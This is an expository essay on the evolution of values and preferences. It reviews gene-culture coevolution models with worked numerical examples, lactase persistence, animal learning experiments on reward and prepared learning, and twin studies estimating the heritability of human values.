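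The games also leave out how people arrive at their choices. Two foragers with α = 1.2 end up at 0.4 each because the model assumes they find the point where neither wants to change. Repeated games may have many such points, and the outcome can depend on how the players learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) lets selection act on the learning rules themselves. In its examples, learners who take account of the other player's payoff reach outcomes that two selfish players could also have sustained. An observer therefore needs to know how a pair learns, as well as the game's payoffs, to predict which outcome they will reach.

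In most of these models, a preference passes from parent to child unchanged. But children can also learn preferences from parents and friends, so a preference may spread through copying, even if the people who hold it have no more children than anyone else.

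## Models of joint genetic and cultural inheritance

Gene-culture models combine genetic inheritance with cultural transmission, the passing on of traits by learning from other people. For example, a girl who loves honey cake may have received from her mother both genes that helped build her brain and an example to copy.

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted the work. Children can resemble their parents because they share genes with them or because they learned from them, and the models were meant to show how much each contributes.

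### One generation of genes and learning

Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976), in *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, studied selection on a learned trait. In their main model, everyone is born without a certain skill. A child's chance of learning it depends on the child's own genotype and on whether the teaching parent has the skill. Skilled people survive at a different rate from unskilled people, so selection acts directly on the skill and only indirectly on the genes.

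A simplified version has one parent per child and a value instead of a skill, such as a strong attachment to the village feasts. Each child inherits its parent's genotype, A or a. The two genotypes are equally common, and 40% of the adults with each genotype hold the value. A child acquires it with these probabilities:

| Child's genotype | Parent holds the value | Parent does not |
|---|---|---|
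| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that the value makes no difference to how many children people have. Then 40% of children have a parent who holds it, and the share of children who acquire it is

- 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 for genotype A
- 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 for genotype a

which makes 0.42 of all children.

Now suppose that holders have 1.5 times as many children as other adults, perhaps because families that feast together help each other through bad years. Holders are 40% of the adults but now have half of the children, so the shares become

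- 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 for genotype A
- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 for genotype a

which makes 0.475 of all children.

In this model, a child with genotype A and a parent who holds the value has a 0.9 probability of holding it too, whether or not selection favoured the value. When only the genotype is known, the probability is 0.60 if selection favoured the value and 0.54 if it did not. The genome and the parent's value together screen off selection, but the genome alone does not, because selection changed how likely the child's parent is to hold the value.

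The same calculation works for any generation. Let k be the share of adults with a given genotype who hold the value, b₁ and b₀ the chances of acquiring it from a parent who does or does not hold it, and 1 + s the number of children that holders have for each child of a non-holder. The share in the next generation is

k′ = [k(1 + s)b₁ + (1 − k)b₀] / (1 + sk)

A recursion is an equation that gives a population's next state from its present one. McElreath and Henrich explain that a modeller can use recursions to convert events in individual lives into small evolutionary changes, and work out from those changes where the population will settle.

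Genotype frequencies begin to change one generation later. By then 60% of the adults with genotype A hold the value, compared with 35% of those with genotype a, so A adults have more children on average. The share of A rises from 50% to about 52.5%. Genotype affects reproduction only indirectly, because people with genotype A learn the useful value more easily.

Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza found that a gene can spread in this way even if it does not affect learning. In one of their models, every child copies the teaching parent exactly. Suppose that 90% of people with two copies of a genetic variant start with the skill, along with 50% of those with one copy and 10% of those with none, and that skilled people are 1.5 times as likely to survive as others. The variant's frequency then rises from 50% to at least 65%, only because its carriers were more often skilled to begin with. A researcher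 who found signs of selection on this variant would be wrong to conclude that it helps people learn the skill.

### Whom children copy

Many children learn from people other than their parents. In the models of *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, a child copies its parent with probability v and otherwise copies a random adult. The random adult may have no children, so copying random adults weakens the effect of selection. If v is one half in the feast example, 45% of children learn from someone who holds the value. A child with genotype A then acquires it with probability 0.57, halfway between the figures with and without selection.

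The importance of parents varies between societies and between traits. Fogarty and colleagues describe a 1986 field study of the Aka people in the Central African Republic, in which Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated that learning from parents was extremely important for children. But the study was about practical skills, and children may acquire values differently.

Children also favour some examples over others. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson built such learning biases into models of cultural evolution. *Model 4*, part of an online tutorial on these models, distinguishes direct bias from indirect bias. In direct bias, also called content bias, learners prefer certain traits whoever displays them. For example, a honey cake recipe may spread because people who taste the cake like it. In indirect bias, learners prefer to copy certain people. One form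 is prestige bias, a tendency to copy people whom others admire.

Conformity is a third bias, which *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* defines as a disproportionate tendency to adopt the most common behaviour. Suppose each child observes three random adults and copies the majority. If 60% of adults hold a value, 64.8% of children will acquire it (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), but if 40% hold it, only 35.2% will. Two villages that start at 60% and 40% can therefore become more different, even if their children have the same bias.

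These biases belong to the learning process (L) in Pope's equation. Selection may well have produced them, since a child who copied successful foragers would have avoided many mistakes. But the effect of a bias depends on the people around the learner, and so do the learner's criteria for choosing whom to copy. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, suggest that medieval French serfs probably imitated other serfs rather than nobles. Nobles had higher status, but people thought of them as a different order of human being, and learners also prefer to copy people like themselves.

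### Values that spread at a cost to reproduction

If people can copy a value from someone who is not their parent, the value can spread even if it reduces the number of children its holders have. *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) defines fitness as how effectively a trait spreads. A cultural trait therefore has its own fitness, which depends on how many people learn it.

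In their model, a person's behaviour depends on both their genotype and their "culturetype", the cultural message they carry. That behaviour determines both genetic and cultural fitness. Selection moves the genotype towards higher genetic fitness and the culturetype towards higher cultural fitness. It stops when changing the genotype alone would not raise genetic fitness and changing the culturetype alone would not raise cultural fitness, which is a Nash equilibrium like those in the honey game. Behaviour at this equilibrium need not maximise either genetic or cultural fitness.

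Two chromosomes in the same body do not conflict in this way, because they pass to offspring by the same rules and so have the same fitness. Culture is passed on by different rules. Parents pass on their genes at conception but teach for years, a mother and father may teach unequal amounts, and unrelated people can learn from either of them. Early learning can also affect later learning. Boyd and Richerson mention celibate priesthoods as a possible case of people putting resources into cultural "offspring" rather than genetic ones.

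A value could spread even if the people who hold it have fewer children. Suppose that 40% of adults hold a religious value and have half as many children as other adults, so that only 25% of children have a parent who holds it. Suppose also that 80% of teachers hold it. If half of the children copy a parent and half copy a teacher, and all copy exactly, then 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 52.5% of the children will hold the value, compared with 40% of the adults.

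A harmful custom can spread within families too. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza modelled the custom of eating or sniffing dead relatives, which transmitted the fatal disease kuru in New Guinea. They assumed that all of a couple's children adopt the custom if either parent practises it. While the custom is rare, most practitioners marry non-practitioners and pass it to all their children, whereas they would pass a rare gene to only half of them. The custom can therefore spread if practitioners are more than half as likely to survive as other people.

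An opposing argument holds that genetic selection should prevent such results. Rogers (1988) describes it in *Does biology constrain culture*. If culturally acquired behaviour tended to reduce fitness, selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture, so behaviour should tend to increase fitness whether or not people learn it from others. Boyd and Richerson accept a limited version of this, in which the capacity for culture must increase fitness on average but individual cultural traits can still reduce it. Their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* discusses the demographic transition, the historical fall in birth rates, in its chapter on conflicts between genetic and cultural evolution.

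The argument about averages therefore explains little about any particular value. Explaining why a girl admires celibate priests also requires the history of that admiration, including the priests who taught it. Those priests may have no descendants, so their success as teachers is not part of her selection history. Pope's equation can accommodate this second history because that history, too, reaches her only through the people, stories and institutions in her environment.

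### Dairying and the ability to digest milk

People also change the conditions under which later generations live and reproduce. Biologists call this niche construction, in which organisms alter their environment and so alter the selection that they or their descendants face. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* describes two cultural forms, in which a cultural trait changes either how another cultural trait spreads or the selection on genes.

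Dairying is the standard example of the second form. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, but in most humans its activity falls sharply after weaning. Fresh milk may then give them stomach pain or diarrhoea. Other people inherit the ability to keep producing the enzyme, which is called lactase persistence. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, report that the main European variant is recent and has been under strong selection. Ancient DNA shows that the variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. Lactase persistence is unlikely to help people without fresh milk, so dairying probably had to come before strong selection for the trait.

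*Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72% of people in medieval Germany had lactase persistence, compared with 71–80% in Germany and Austria today. It dates the selection for this trait in Europe to roughly between 3000 BC and AD 1200. Lactase persistence has evolved independently at least five times in European, Middle Eastern and African populations.

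Researchers disagree about why lactase persistence was useful. Gerbault, Moret and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence*, compared the hypothesis that herding peoples gained nutrition from milk with the hypothesis that milk helped people at high latitudes absorb calcium, because weak sunlight left them short of vitamin D. Dairying does not always lead to the trait. *Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders consume a lot of dairy but lack lactase persistence. Rigoli and Lennon add that a 2022 study by Evershed and colleagues questioned the usual account that regular dairy consumption drove selection for the trait. These doubts concern what made the trait advantageous, and both hypotheses that Gerbault and colleagues compared still require people to have had milk.

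The case adds two connections to the causal graph for a girl born into a dairying family today. The first is that her ancestors' culture affected both natural selection among them and the herds, recipes and habits passed down to her. Fixing her environment blocks that path, as it did in the example of the valley rich in wild honey.

The second connection is through her gut, which Pope's three factors don't include. Two girls alike in all three factors could acquire different tastes for milk because only one produces lactase, and their ancestry would help predict which one does.

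### How other people's values become one's own

Gene-culture models usually summarise learning with a single number, such as the 0.9 in the feast example. Rigoli and Lennon examine what happens inside the learner. They distinguish innate incentives, such as food and pain, from acquired incentives, which are outcomes that a person was at first indifferent to but came to value for their own sake.

They describe two ways of acquiring an incentive. One is conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes valuable because it comes before something already rewarding. It can keep that value even when the original reward is no longer appealing. Rats that had seen a light before receiving sugar water still pressed a lever to see the light after researchers had made the sugar water repellent to them. Conditioned reinforcement also works when a child watches someone else receive a reward.

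Imitative incentive learning requires only that the learner sees what others pursue. In one experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs for doing a task. Afterwards, the discs improved their performance, which suggests that the children had come to want them.

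In Rigoli and Lennon's framework, the structure of a society determines which rewards and punishments its members experience, and learners imitate the values of the people around them. A French serf might come to value obedience because the local lord punished disobedience. When a society changes, new rewards favour new values, while imitation of the majority tends to preserve the old ones. Some historians argue that after the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, the surviving peasants had more bargaining power and came to want freedom and autonomy.

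The historical cases illustrate the framework but do not test it. Even in the present, it is hard to tell whether someone has acquired a new value. A man who copies an admired person's haircut may have come to like it for its own sake, or he may want the admiration it brings. Rigoli and Lennon say research has not yet settled when copying prestigious people creates new ends. The framework also assumes that innate incentives are the same in every culture, so it leaves out how genetic differences might affect what people learn to value.

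In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposes a faster way to acquire values, in which believing that something is good directly changes how it feels. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive, and activity in the brain's reward regions changes accordingly. Children who hear that one invented group is good and another is bad form matching attitudes, but pairing the groups with pleasant and unpleasant things does not have this effect.

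Carruthers finds this puzzling, because pleasure and pain should track what is good or bad for an animal, and beliefs are often wrong. He proposes that our ancestors risked ridicule or exclusion if they did not share their tribe's tastes and rules, so selection favoured a mechanism that quickly turned beliefs about value into feelings. He thinks a child who believes an act is forbidden immediately begins to dislike it, and that other people's approval and disapproval then strengthen the new value through ordinary reward learning.

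Other people's good fortune can be rewarding too. Experimenters have randomly assigned strangers to groups and measured activity in the ventral striatum, a reward region of the brain, when participants learned that a fellow group member had received something good. Participants with more activity there also gave more to their own group.

The evidence that beliefs can change feelings is stronger than the evidence that one evolved mechanism is responsible. Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which people came to prefer an option because they wrongly believed they had chosen it. In one, participants saw two flashes of light, were told they had just picked Paris over London as a holiday destination, and then rated Paris more highly. He sees no advantage in this change, so he treats it as a by-product of a general mechanism. He calls the argument speculative and allows that several separate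 mechanisms may have merged. For moral rules, his main evidence is that children adopt them too quickly for conditioning to be the cause, but ruling out conditioning would not establish his own explanation.

An observer who knew exactly how beliefs affect a person's feelings would not need to settle this dispute to predict that person's values, but would need a fuller record of the environment. If Carruthers is right, that record has to include what adults told a child about foods she never tasted and strangers she never met, as well as the rewards she received.

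### Fixing an environment that selection helped to make

Selection affected which adults had children, what those adults found easy to learn and, through them, which customs survived. Fixing a child's environment therefore means specifying the people and things the child actually encountered. In the feast example, recording that 40% of adults in the village hold the value would not be enough, because the observer needs to know whether this child's own parent holds it.

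If we ask instead what difference selection made to the children's values, we have to let the environment change with selection, because selection helped to produce it. As in Lewens's case of the neighbours, selection then makes a difference, because without it fewer children would have had parents who held the value.

The link between selection and surroundings also makes Pope's equation hard to test on people. A researcher would need to compare people with different selection histories who grew up in the same surroundings. Such people are scarce where ancestors passed on both their genes and their way of life. Adoptees and the children of migrants come closest.

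## Animal experiments that change the reward, the environment or the ancestry

Researchers cannot change people's ancestry, but they can breed fruit flies for dozens of generations, raise a monkey where it never sees a snake, or disable part of a mouse's reward mechanism. Many of these experiments change only the reward or the environment, so they show whether those two factors affect what animals of similar ancestry want. Pope's equation concerns the reverse case, in which the ancestry differs and the learning process, reward mechanism and environment stay the same.

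### Changing the reward

Saccharin tastes sweet but has no food value, and it passes through a rat's body chemically unchanged. Rats still drink more saccharin solution than water, and they will run a maze or press a bar to get it. If this were because they had learned earlier in life that sweet things are food, hungry rats should lose interest after tasting saccharin many times without getting any food from it. The psychologists Sheffield and Roby found no such loss and concluded in 1950 that the sweet taste is itself the reward. In a later experiment, rats that had saccharin for 165 days in a row showed no decline in their preference for it.

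This preference can leave a rat worse fed. In 1967 Elliot Valenstein reported that well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, whereas rats whose food had been restricted for 30 days preferred the saccharin. The food-restricted rats did not always choose saccharin, but Valenstein noted that when they did, they might starve unnecessarily.

Sugar, unlike saccharin, also has effects after an animal swallows it. Researchers can study these effects separately from sweet taste in mice that cannot taste sweetness because they lack a working copy of the gene *Trpm5*. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, female mice could eat both a high-fat feed and chocolate for 24 hours. Ordinary mice ate 9 kilocalories of chocolate and mice without working *Trpm5* ate 3, though both groups ate about the same amount of the feed.

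Mice that cannot taste sweetness can still learn to prefer sugar. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an experiment in which such mice received sugar on one side of a cage and a calorie-free sweetener on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups developed preferences of 70% and 79% for the sugar side, where 50% would mean no preference. In a third group of these mice, researchers had destroyed a set of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Their sugar had the same calories, but they showed no preference (50%). One of the two comparisons with the controls fell short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, which weakens the evidence.

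In both cases, the animals' preferences followed the reward rather than the food value. Animals preferred saccharin, which is rewarding but has no food value, and the mice without those neurons did not prefer food that nourished them but gave them no reward.

A reward can also make an animal prefer an arbitrary cue. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes an experiment that Garvin Holman published in 1968. Hungry rats drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes, and Holman then put food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour, although the solution contained no calories and they had never tasted the food.

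Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found, in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, that sweet taste alone made animals prefer a substance and consume more of it, but was a much weaker reinforcer than sweet taste with nutrition. Animals responded more and more for sucrose over time, but not for a taste without food value.

Calories cannot explain all of animals' food preferences. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice at first preferred an artificial sweetener to a fat emulsion, but their preference changed within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They also switched to fat when the alternative was a sugar solution with the same number of calories. What happens after swallowing therefore affects preference through particular signals in the body, and fat and sugar can produce different signals.

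Calories are only a stand-in for fitness, and none of these experiments measured how many offspring an animal left. The experiments support the part of Pope's picture in which the reward mechanism shapes an individual's preferences without responding to fitness itself. They also imply that an observer must record both how sugar tastes to the girl who loves honey cake and whatever her body signals to her brain after she swallows the cake.

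### Changing the environment

A fruit fly's preferences depend on its experience. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) gave some flies pleasant apple-flavoured food and unpleasant orange-flavoured food, and gave others the opposite. They released the flies in a large greenhouse with scented traps. The flies that had eaten pleasant apple food were more likely than the others to go to the smell of apple.

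Cook and Mineka (1989) ran a more demanding test in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. They already knew that most laboratory-reared monkeys are not afraid of snakes at first but quickly become so after watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one. They asked whether the same experience could make a monkey afraid of flowers.

They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the films so that the same fearful behaviour appeared to be a reaction to smaller toy snakes in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys with no experience of snakes or flowers each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

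Before and after the films, each monkey had to reach over an object to get a treat. At first, both groups reached quickly over the toy snakes or flowers. After the films, the monkeys in the snake group took much longer to reach over the snakes and showed more signs of distress, such as clutching the cage and grimacing. The flower group still reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, every film showed both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In one version, the filmed monkey feared the crocodile and stayed calm with the rabbit, and in the other it did the reverse. The observers that saw fear of the crocodile became afraid of it. Those that saw fear of the rabbit became afraid of neither toy, although their film showed the same terror and the same crocodile. Being upset by the film was therefore not enough to make a monkey fear the crocodile.

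In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned at about the same rate whether snakes or flowers signalled that food was coming, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

These experiments show that the environment affects what an animal learns but is not enough to predict it. Monkeys acquired a fear of the snake or crocodile only if they saw another monkey show that fear, but a film of a monkey showing equal fear of flowers did not teach them to fear flowers. To predict this difference, an observer would also need to know that the learning process connects fear with snakes more readily than with flowers.

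Cook and Mineka thought it highly likely that this bias came from evolution, since the monkeys had no experience of the objects. They acknowledged having little direct evidence that snakes or crocodiles had preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys. They also could not say which features of the toys mattered, because the toys were not slimy and did not smell or move suddenly. They also proposed studying primates whose ancestors had lived without predatory snakes. If those primates lacked the bias, the evolutionary explanation would be stronger. That result would not affect Pope's equation, because the two kinds of primate would have different learning processes.

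### The same punishment and different cues

Psychologists call an inherited readiness to learn some connections more easily than others prepared learning. The best-known example comes from Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and their licking also set off a light and a noise. Some rats then received an electric shock, while a toxin or X-rays made others ill. The rats learned to avoid different cues depending on the punishment:

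| Cue | After shock | After illness |
|---|---|---|
| Light and noise | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Taste | Not avoided | Avoided |

The result depends on the combination of cue and punishment, so the bias must concern which cues go with which consequences. If taste were simply easier to notice than light and noise, the rats should have avoided it after shock as well as after illness, and if illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, it should have taught them to avoid light and noise as well as taste.

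Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. His group then repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. The rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets with a particular taste after illness. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls but later research supplied them.

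The rats avoided the taste even though X-rays or a toxin had made them ill. A bias toward linking illness with taste probably helped their ancestors, because spoiled or poisonous food often has a distinctive taste, whereas a light or a noise rarely has anything to do with an upset stomach. To predict what the rats would avoid in the laboratory, one had to know about this bias as well as the true cause of the illness.

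### Changing the ancestry

Nobody observed the ancestors of Garcia's rats or Cook and Mineka's monkeys, so the evolutionary explanation of their biases is an inference. With insects, researchers can control selection and observe the result.

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept populations of flies for 51 generations under conditions intended to favour learning. The flies could lay their eggs on an orange-flavoured or a pineapple-flavoured medium, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Selection favoured flies that still avoided that flavour several hours later, when the quinine had gone. The populations evolved to learn better.

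Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that having the improved learning ability reduced the flies' fitness whether or not they used it, and that using it reduced their fitness further. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such reductions may be one reason why wild flies do not learn better than they do.

Mery also used flies to test how learning affects the evolution of inborn behaviour, a question Hinton and Nowlan had studied by simulation. He selected some populations to lay eggs on orange and others to lay them on pineapple. In half of the selection regimes, the flies could also learn from a bad experience which fruit to avoid. Flies in those regimes became better learners, even though the favoured fruit never changed within a population. The chance to learn sped up the evolution of an inborn preference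 in one case and slowed it in another.

The biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens selected for what flies learn about. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a blog post on animal learning, describes the design. The flies could choose between two egg-laying sites that differed in colour and smell. In some populations, colour was the better guide to which site to avoid after an encounter with quinine, and in others smell was.

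After 40 generations, the flies' learning abilities had changed in line with these reliabilities. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that some populations had evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others the reverse. This is direct evidence that selection can produce prepared learning. It does not prove that selection produced the biases of rats and monkeys, but it makes that explanation more credible.

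The reliability of a cue can also affect learning within one lifetime. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* reports that female seed beetles with a reliable cue found uninfested seeds faster than beetles with an unreliable cue or none, and improved more quickly from one run to the next. A difference in learning between two populations could therefore reflect recent experience unless researchers control that experience.

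*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes successful selection for learning in another insect, a wasp. Females laid eggs in hosts on a yellow or blue background and chose between the two colours a day later. In four selected lines, only females that chose the colour they had trained on produced the next generation, while in four control lines the researchers picked females at random. Within ten generations, all four selected lines had become better at associating a colour with hosts, while the control lines showed no consistent change.

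Other attempts have failed. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, selection for learning changed how the flies climbed but not their learning or memory. A researcher who knew only that the ancestors had been selected for learning would have made the wrong prediction about their descendants.

### Why a difference between the lines does not refute the claim

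Suppose a researcher trains flies from both kinds of population in Dunlap and Stephens's experiment on a blue medium that smells of banana and contains quinine. She then removes the quinine and offers each fly a choice between a blue medium with a new smell and a green one that smells of banana. Flies whose ancestors could rely on smell will tend to avoid the banana medium, and those whose ancestors could rely on colour will tend to avoid the blue one. Ancestry helps predict what the flies choose, even though they have all had the same experience with quinine.

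As with the children who started out with different appetites for honey and nuts, this counts only against a claim that leaves out the learning process, which differs between the two kinds of fly. In symbols, the experiment would show that

P(V | S, R, E) ≠ P(V | R, E)

and Pope's claim is that the two sides become equal once L appears in both.

The difference could also lie outside the rules of learning. Flies might seem to learn better because their reward mechanism has changed and they find quinine more bitter. This is a possible objection to experiments with a single kind of cue, but it is less convincing against Dunlap and Stephens's results. A general increase in sensitivity to quinine should improve learning about both colour and smell, so it could not by itself explain why one population did better with colour and the other with smell. However, sharper eyesight in one population and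 a keener sense of smell in the other might explain it. Mery notes that researchers once attributed differences in learning between species to differences in perception or movement.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare animals that have different selection histories but the same learning process, reward mechanism and environment. If the animals still came to want different things, and the researchers could rule out a matching error and any other open path, Pope's equation would be false. The reward and environment experiments do not make this comparison because they change R and E respectively. The breeding experiments change S, but they succeed only if L changes too.

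*Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* comes closer. It compared wild flies from native and introduced populations of one species in 1,042 tests. In the first eight hours after training, both groups laid between 55% and 58% of their eggs on the correct medium, and a statistical analysis showed no difference in how well they had learned. The two groups seem to have learned similarly despite their different recent histories. But the study did not establish that they had the same reward mechanism. It also measured learning by the flies' choice of medium, so there was no separate preference with which to test whether ancestry still mattered.

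A researcher could try to create a match by reversing selection. She could breed one line of flies to learn about odour for 40 generations, then breed it in the opposite direction until it learned like an unselected line. The two lines would have different histories but similar scores. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a laboratory's account of its research on prepared learning, reports that the laboratory lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown, so she would have to start with new flies or with lines that survive elsewhere.

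She would also have to control for parents' effects on their offspring. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* points out that differences in learning may come from genes or from circumstances such as diet. Both lines should therefore eat the same food for several generations before the test. With rats, she could swap newborn litters between mothers (cross-fostering). This would equalise maternal care after birth but not conditions in the womb.

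Matching individual animals on a test score is less reliable than it sounds. Suppose that 80% of flies in a selected line learn quickly about odour, compared with 30% in an unselected line. After training, quick learners avoid a smell with probability 0.9 and slow learners with probability 0.6, whichever line they come from. Pope's equation is then true of these flies by assumption. Without any matching, the probabilities of avoidance are:

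- in the selected line, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84
- in the unselected line, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69

Now suppose the researcher keeps only flies that pass a learning test, which quick learners pass 80% of the time and slow learners 20% of the time. Among the flies that pass, about 94% of those from the selected line are quick learners, compared with 63% of those from the unselected line. The probability of avoiding the smell is about 0.88 for flies that pass from the selected line and 0.79 for those from the unselected line. Ancestry still seems to matter, but only because the test is imperfect. Testing each fly many times would reduce the error, but each test would also give the fly more experience.

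Deciding what to match is also difficult. If the researcher matches flies on the same choice she later uses to measure preference, their preferences will agree whether or not the claim is true. If she matches them on one task and tests them on another, the match may not carry over. Garcia and Koelling's rats readily learned to avoid a taste paired with illness but not one paired with shock, so a single score for "learning" would have described them badly. A convincing match would have to cover many combinations of cue and consequence, or rest on a detailed comparison of the animals' brains.

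### From flies and rats to people

The traits these animals share with people vary from one experiment to another. According to *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*, both rodents and humans seem to like sweetness from birth, so the saccharin experiments are relevant to the girl's pleasure in sugar. They help much less to explain why a feast seems incomplete to her without honey cake.

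Fear offers a closer comparison. Cook and Mineka observe that people often have phobias of snakes, spiders and heights but rarely of hammers, guns or electrical outlets, which may be just as likely to accompany a painful experience. In laboratory studies, researchers paired pictures with electric shocks and measured skin changes that accompany sweating. After the shocks stopped, people's responses to snakes and spiders usually lasted longer than their responses to flowers and mushrooms, although some studies failed to find this. The volunteers had also heard about snakes all their lives. Cook and Mineka used laboratory-reared monkeys because nobody can find human adults without such knowledge.

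In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) draw on the human and monkey evidence to propose that evolution produced a special system for fear. They argue that this system responds automatically to things that threatened our ancestors, has its own brain circuitry and is largely beyond conscious control. If they are right, fear of snakes may be a poor model for a value such as fairness, which people argue about and sometimes revise.

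Most preferences in these experiments are also short-lived compared with human values. In the study of native and introduced flies, training had a significantly weaker effect 8 to 20 hours afterwards than in the first 8 hours. In Cook and Mineka's earlier experiments, monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, much as people acquire many of their values by watching others, and kept the fear for at least three months. But learning from a film of a terrified monkey is simpler than learning from years of stories, rules and explanations.

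The breeding experiments are the least like human life. Forty generations of people would take about a thousand years, and no researcher has controlled selection in a human population for that long. The fly experiments show that selection can change which connections an animal learns easily, but they don't establish whether it gave a particular group of people a particular bias. We rarely know how reliable the relevant cues were for those people's ancestors.

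## What twin, family and migration studies show about human values

Researchers try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing people who differ more in one than in the other. Twins, adoptees and the children of immigrants make such comparisons possible.

Most of these researchers measure values with questionnaires. In one common questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rate how much they resemble each one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz grouped such answers into ten basic values, which are much more abstract than a taste for a particular food. He arranged them along two dimensions. One runs from caring about other people's welfare to pursuing one's own power and success, and the other runs from welcoming change to preferring safety and tradition.

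### How twins give an estimate of heritability

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins have almost the same genome, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The classical twin method compares how closely the two kinds of twins resemble each other (Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, 2023, *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*).

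Write h² for heritability, c² for the share of the variation that goes with the environment twins have in common, and e² for the rest. If genes simply add up and the method's other assumptions hold, then

correlation between identical twins = h² + c²

correlation between fraternal twins = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½h², so heritability is twice the difference between the correlations. Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.40 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.20. The estimates are:

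- heritability: 2 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.40
- shared environment: 0.40 − 0.40 = 0
- everything else: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

The remaining 60% includes the effects of friends the twins don't share, chance differences in development and measurement error in the questionnaire. If fraternal twins had correlated at 0.30 instead, genetic differences and the shared environment would each have accounted for 20% of the variation.

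The twin method assumes that parents do not choose partners who resemble them in the trait. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the calculation underestimates heritability. The method also assumes that the environments that affect the trait are as similar for fraternal twins as for identical ones. Hagenbeek and colleagues report that researchers have tested this assumption many times and that it holds for most traits.

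Twin estimates of heritability are more doubtful when twins influence each other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, applied the standard method to the earnings of American twins. They found substantial heritability even for the part of earnings that depends on which firm a person works for, but this estimate fell substantially when they left out pairs who worked at the same firm. Twins may also talk each other into religious or political views. If identical twins did this more than fraternal twins, and it raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.35 to 0.40, it would add ten percentage points to the estimate of heritability.

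It is unclear how often this happens. In *The Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins (LIST) Reaches Adolescence* (Vertsberger, Abramson and Knafo-Noam, 2019), parents described three-year-old identical twins as closer to each other and more dependent on each other than fraternal twins. But in an experiment at six and a half, identical twins treated each other no more generously than fraternal twins did.

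### What the studies of values found

Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). For most values in most studies, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. Heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, excluding any that were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The environment that family members share generally had weaker effects, and the environment they do not share contributed to every value.

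Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 together with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers, because data from twins alone cannot show why children resemble their parents. If parents pass on values by teaching and example, children's values should resemble their parents' more than their shared genes would predict.

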